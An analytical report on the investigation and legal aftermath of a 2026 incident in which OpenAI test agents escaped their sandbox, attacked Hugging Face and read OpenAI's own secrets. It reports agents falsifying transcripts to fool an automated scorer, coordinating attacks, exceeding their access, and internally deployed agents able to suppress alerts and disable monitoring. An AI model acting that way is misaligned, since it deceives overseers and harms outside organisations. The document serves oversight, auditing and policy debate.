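The main outside check on OpenAI's account is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026.

They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym and set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

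None of the questions concerned production systems. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 fell outside the dates covered. Even within those dates, the agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm its contents.

The inquiry therefore neither confirms nor refutes any claim that the test was separate from production. OpenAI's report accurately describes the inquiry as an assessment of model behavior, but mentions it in the paragraph directly after the claim of no impact on customers, so a hurried reader could assume that the outside researchers had checked that claim too.

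The inquiry was serious work within its limits. The researchers had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, it provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for agents that used the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts in total. The team also received 1.2 million entries from the board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

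METR says it significantly expanded and revised its findings after each return visit, so an investigator's right to ask for more data matters a great deal. The data a company first selects reflects what it already suspects, even if it chooses in good faith, so an investigator who sees only that data can't say much about what happened elsewhere.

The team also tested how complete its data was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, but that gaps in those transcripts left it with only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

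An outside checker could test production in a similar way, by taking 100 logins that the identity system recorded and checking whether each one also appears in the production logs. If ten were missing, the company could not rely on those logs to rule out access that nobody knew about.

The researchers couldn't run the internal-only research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, and they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. Both kinds of access would have helped. They could request data and question staff, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

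### Altered transcripts and AI analysts

An automated search by METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. That estimate is probably somewhat low, because the search missed some cases that the researchers knew about.

METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, though it acknowledges that it might not be able to see more sophisticated falsification. It thought large-scale falsification was unlikely because it would have expected to also find cases larger than the small tests but short of a complete cover-up. This reasoning is reasonable for the period METR studied, but less so for July 19, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

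OpenAI answered that the tampering it observed had not affected the logs its graders and monitors "ultimately see". It also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. METR likewise found that, in the cases it saw, agents were trying to fool the automated scorer.

OpenAI may have meant different records from the transcripts METR received, but METR guessed that a grader checking how an agent had found its answer would have used similar transcripts. OpenAI could resolve this by letting an outsider compare the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors saw.

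The falsified transcripts do not directly contradict the claim about customers, because a login to a production system should also leave a record in that system. But they mean that reading an agent's transcript is not enough for OpenAI to rule out that the agent entered production. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security, according to the summary in *Updates*, METR's list of publications.

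Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The researchers could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers could only partly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

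Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no case in which Sol lied about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's model. That would have reduced the risk that the analyst would side with the agents it was studying, but would not have prevented ordinary mistakes.

METR says its work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. An inquiry into whether a lab separates testing from production might rely on AI less, because ordinary software can search login records for a stolen credential, while working out why an agent joined an attack means interpreting long passages of reasoning. If the company shares the records, the claims that METR's agreement left out may therefore be easier to check than the questions METR answered.

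### What CrowdStrike's involvement adds

CrowdStrike probably saw more of the relevant evidence than METR did, because its work for OpenAI began early in the response and covered OpenAI's own network. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had brought in CrowdStrike and others to validate "key findings" and help improve its security.

OpenAI's technical report neither lists those findings nor summarizes CrowdStrike's conclusions. CrowdStrike may have examined production logs and confirmed that no agent got in, or it may have checked only the sequence of events in the research cluster. Readers can't tell which, so its involvement adds little to the public evidence for the claim about customers.

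The technical report also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often hire investigators this way, partly because it can help keep their reports confidential if someone sues. This arrangement makes publication less likely, but it doesn't suggest that the investigation was poor.

A company can publish more than this. After an attacker broke into the software company Klue in June 2026, Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) gave the date CrowdStrike finished its investigation and summarized the findings. Klue says it put no constraints on the scope and gave the investigators broad access to all its environments, backups, logs and engineers. After its own breach in 2023, Cloudflare also published the result of CrowdStrike's work. Both companies wrote the accounts themselves, so readers still have to trust them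 to report the findings fairly, but Klue's summary does tell readers where the investigators could look.

OpenAI says its investigation and repairs were also subject to review by its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of its own safety leaders, and by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies can presumably see records that OpenAI would not show outsiders. But the technical report does not give their conclusions, so they too offer the public little evidence about production.

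### The price of access

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

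Critics objected to these terms soon after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who compared the incident to a plane crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited an investigation in this way.

Some LessWrong comments were harsher. One reader argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse to let the researchers back in after the next incident. Another thought METR should have withdrawn when it became clear that agents had begun coordinating before the period METR could study. Others defended the inquiry as much better than having only OpenAI's account, and one pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data.

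METR explained in a footnote why it accepted the terms. It valued being involved early, while OpenAI was still investigating. Its work also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a hostile report would discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

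I think the critics are right that METR depended on OpenAI, but the published findings suggest that OpenAI's terms limited what METR could study more than what it could report. METR published things that a company looking only for good publicity would not have wanted. It disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, reported the falsified transcripts, and listed what it had not been allowed to study.

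The free credits seem easier to do without. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably have paid for the models itself. It would still have needed OpenAI to raise the team's usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The narrow scope limited what METR could report about separation more than the right to redact did. Even with full control over the wording of its report, METR would have had nothing to report about production within that scope.

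### Inquiries that could examine production

METR had proposed something more thorough the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. They would be able to

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behavior;
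- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was a narrower one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stressed in advance that the inquiry would not be a comprehensive search for root causes.

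A root-cause investigation could test two of the claims about production. Researchers could run the July models with a product's safeguards to check whether the safeguards would have stopped them. They might also be able to tell from training data whether the research model had influenced a model that customers use. But METR designed the investigation it proposed to explain why models misbehave, so it might not include a search for stolen credentials that work in production.

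An accident board could examine those credentials without the company's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. That board can demand evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. A similar body for AI could demand the list of 956 secrets, the production logs and testimony from the staff who handled the alerts.

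To protect companies, Arnold and Llerena would limit the body's power. It could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, would have to investigate only that incident, and would keep some information confidential. Those limits need careful drafting. If the trigger were harm to another company, OpenAI could argue that July 19 was a separate event outside the body's authority, because it maintains that the agents' actions against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

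An audit with a stated scope is less ambitious and could happen before anything goes wrong. The auditor examines the evidence for a specific claim and publishes a judgment. METR already does this for Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In its review of a report on sabotage, METR (2025) found the evidence reasonably complete and Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. But METR (2026) concluded that a later report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

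The negative review matters because METR again depended on a company's cooperation and still published an unwelcome result. An auditor could assess an isolation claim the same way. The lab would provide its map of connections and credentials, and the auditor would report whether the evidence showed there was no usable path from testing to production.

Auditors could also attack the boundary. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks in 2026 testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. To test separation rather than monitoring, auditors could start with control of a research machine and try to reach production systems.

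The arrangements differ in what they could establish and how far anyone has adopted them.

| Arrangement | Who decides what investigators see | What it could verify about production | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short inquiry on agreed questions | The lab | Only what the lab agrees to include | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, with production excluded |
| Root-cause investigation | The lab, unless a law gives investigators access | Whether safeguards work and whether the models are related to products | No published example from METR |
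| Audit with a stated scope | The lab, or a law that requires the audit | Any claim in the scope, including isolation | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but no published audit of separation by METR |
| Accident board | The board, within its legal limits | Impact and isolation, if the records survive | Proposed for the United States |

METR is also examining Anthropic's incidents, but its publication list had no report on them as of November 5. In July, six House members from both parties proposed a law to require security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

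Some officials can already demand records from OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, after 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide records. Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the authority and the technical expertise to investigate such an incident. METR has the expertise but depends on OpenAI for access.

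Any later investigation also depends on what OpenAI has kept. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records. If those records include a list of the secrets read on July 19 and production login logs from that day until the secrets were replaced, an investigator could still find out whether any of the secrets worked in production and whether anyone used them there.

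## Does the law treat testing incidents differently?

Many rules written for AI apply only once a company puts a model on the market. General laws on carelessness and deception rarely distinguish between released and unreleased models, and an attorney general can demand a company's records in either case.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI never marketed the research model that led the attack.

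Article 2(8) explicitly excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until its provider places the model on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. An accidental escape from a laboratory doesn't fit that definition, even if the agents attack real companies, so the exclusion probably covers the research model.

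The Commission could still argue that the research model and one of OpenAI's products were the same model. Under its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run counts as a single model. If OpenAI built the research model from the same run as a product it sold in Europe, the duties may already have applied. OpenAI has published too little about the research model's origins for outsiders to tell whether it did.

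If OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, on the European market by July, the exclusion for testing before release no longer applied. Under the guidelines, switching off the model's classifiers would not have made it a new model. OpenAI would then have had to report the attack if it was a "serious incident". The Act limits that term to events such as a death, serious harm to property, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in, which exposed five customer datasets, did not meet that definition.

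The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer about hacking. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code specifically mentions cyberattacks. It also calls for security measures throughout a model's life, including development. However, it can't impose Article 55 on a model that the Act excludes.

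On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a report under the Code would have been due by July 25. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included the AI Office. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, two weeks after the agents' break-in at OpenAI.

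### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers more of a lab's research environment. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. Only one of the law's main duties depends on deployment.

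| Duty | Does it depend on release? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report about a new model | Yes, it is due when the developer deploys the model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No, the framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No, they are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
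| Report critical safety incidents | No, a report is due within 15 days of discovery |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No |

The law requires the framework and the internal-use summaries only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these developers. California keeps the summaries and incident reports out of its public records system, so the public might not learn of an incident even if a lab reported it.

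Despite this reach, the state did not expect a report about Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
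- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and an agent can solve it without deceiving OpenAI. If an agent had killed someone during the test, OpenAI would have had to report it. The July attack fell outside the first three kinds of incident because it did too little harm.

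The fourth category is harder to decide. Snow spoke 16 days before METR reported that agents had falsified parts of 96 transcripts. OpenAI could reply that these forgeries were meant to fool an automated scorer and were too small to make a catastrophe more likely. Agents doing ordinary work may provide a stronger case. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI found in October that agents deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively outside an evaluation, the exclusion would not apply, but the state would still have to show that it increased catastrophic risk.

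Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The July incident closely fits that description. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have the law regulate testing, even of models that customers never use.

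### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act imposed no duties in July because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, required companies to report potential harm, unlike SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Since its definition of an incident largely follows California's, a repeat of the July attack might not be reportable in New York either.

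KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, who could find a weakness in a test environment before an agent does.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. A House bill from July would require security audits of the most powerful models, but it would cover internal testing only if auditors had to examine a lab's research systems as well as its products.

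In September, AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* criticized a Senate proposal and similar remedies for not addressing sandboxes or the rules for capability tests. The proposal, which was still being drafted, would require developers to design products that minimize catastrophic risks. The criticism is fair for a duty limited to products, because a lab could meet that duty and still run a dangerous prototype in a weak sandbox.

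### Liability for harm to outsiders

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, whether or not they have sold anything. If a chemical company's experiment explodes and damages a neighbor's house, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that the chemical was never for sale. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab whose agent breaks into someone else's server during a test.

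The victim still has to prove that the lab was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The last requirement may be difficult to meet after a hack. California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income after the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The same rule could prevent a company from recovering what it spent on investigators and new credentials, whether the agent came from a test or a product.

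Product liability does depend on whether a product was on the market. California courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but they developed this rule for goods that the company had put on the market. So someone harmed by an unreleased model would probably have to prove that the lab was careless, while someone harmed by a commercial model could also argue that the model was defective, if a court accepted that an AI model is a product.

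Criminal liability for hacking depends on intent. According to KQED, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, thought the same intrusion would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if a foreign state had carried it out intentionally. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving intent if a customer's agent had attacked without being asked.

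A company's liability under data-protection law depends mainly on whose information it exposed. Britain's regulator fined LastPass about £1.2 million for failing to protect customers' data in the breach that began in its development environment. If an OpenAI test agent had copied customers' conversations, the company would still have had legal duties to those customers, even though the copying happened during a test.

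### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general have used general powers to investigate OpenAI. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that others asked it to preserve internal documents. Neither step is a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states. It said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, which is wrong if it means the research model. The states' concern about inadequate safeguards would be much the same whether or not the model was released.

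California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit company. It makes two claims:

- OpenAI allegedly violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models.
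- OpenAI's testing is allegedly a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people.

OpenAI cited the missing safeguards to explain why the test was unlike its products, but the state treats them as evidence of fault. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive and protected the public versions, but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" in experiments and training. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta summarizes the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

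In its public response, OpenAI does not argue that testing is exempt. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

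The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI show that it was not unusually careless. It is not a complete defense, because American courts have long held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs had none.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove than the claim about misleading statements. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Capability tests do have social value, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents without losing it. The state may find it harder to show that break-ins at particular organizations interfered with a right belonging to the public. It argues that any system connected to the internet could be next.

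California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money gained unlawfully, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant. Penalties for misleading statements could be far larger. A California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants, counting each deceptive communication separately. A court order dictating how OpenAI may test models could matter more to the company than the money.

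### Where the distinction may still count

In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. This weakens a lab's argument that it could not have foreseen an escape through a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI built a sandbox because an agent taught to hack might attack something else, and the company received warnings in May and June. The argument is even weaker for incidents after July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own conclusion that capable agents can now "work around technical controls" if they lack proper safeguards.

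The purpose of a test also affects which precautions are reasonable. One common way for American courts to think about this compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*P*, leaving it out looks careless when

*B* < Δ*P* × *L*

If a monitor costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million breach from 5 percent to 1 percent, it prevents $4 million in expected losses, so a lab should use it. A classifier's burden is higher in a capability test because it can ruin the measurement. But switching it off makes a breach more likely, so monitors and better containment then reduce the probability of a breach by more.

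A lab can be liable for what it tells customers about a test even if the test never touched their data. To prove a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that a particular customer lost money. Even a literally true statement can deceive. If a test ran with its filters off, the lab can accurately say that it did not reflect production, but it could mislead customers by presenting that statement as proof that their data could not be accessed.

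SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is narrower. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its safety framework, and it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Federal securities law separately protects investors, including when a private company sells shares. Investors may care about a breach that customers never notice, since a lab's research environment can hold its most valuable models. A company can generally stay silent about a fact unless another rule requires disclosure. But if it tells investors that its test systems were separate from production, it can't leave out a material fact when the omission would make that statement misleading. For example, it couldn't leave out that a stolen test credential also worked in production.
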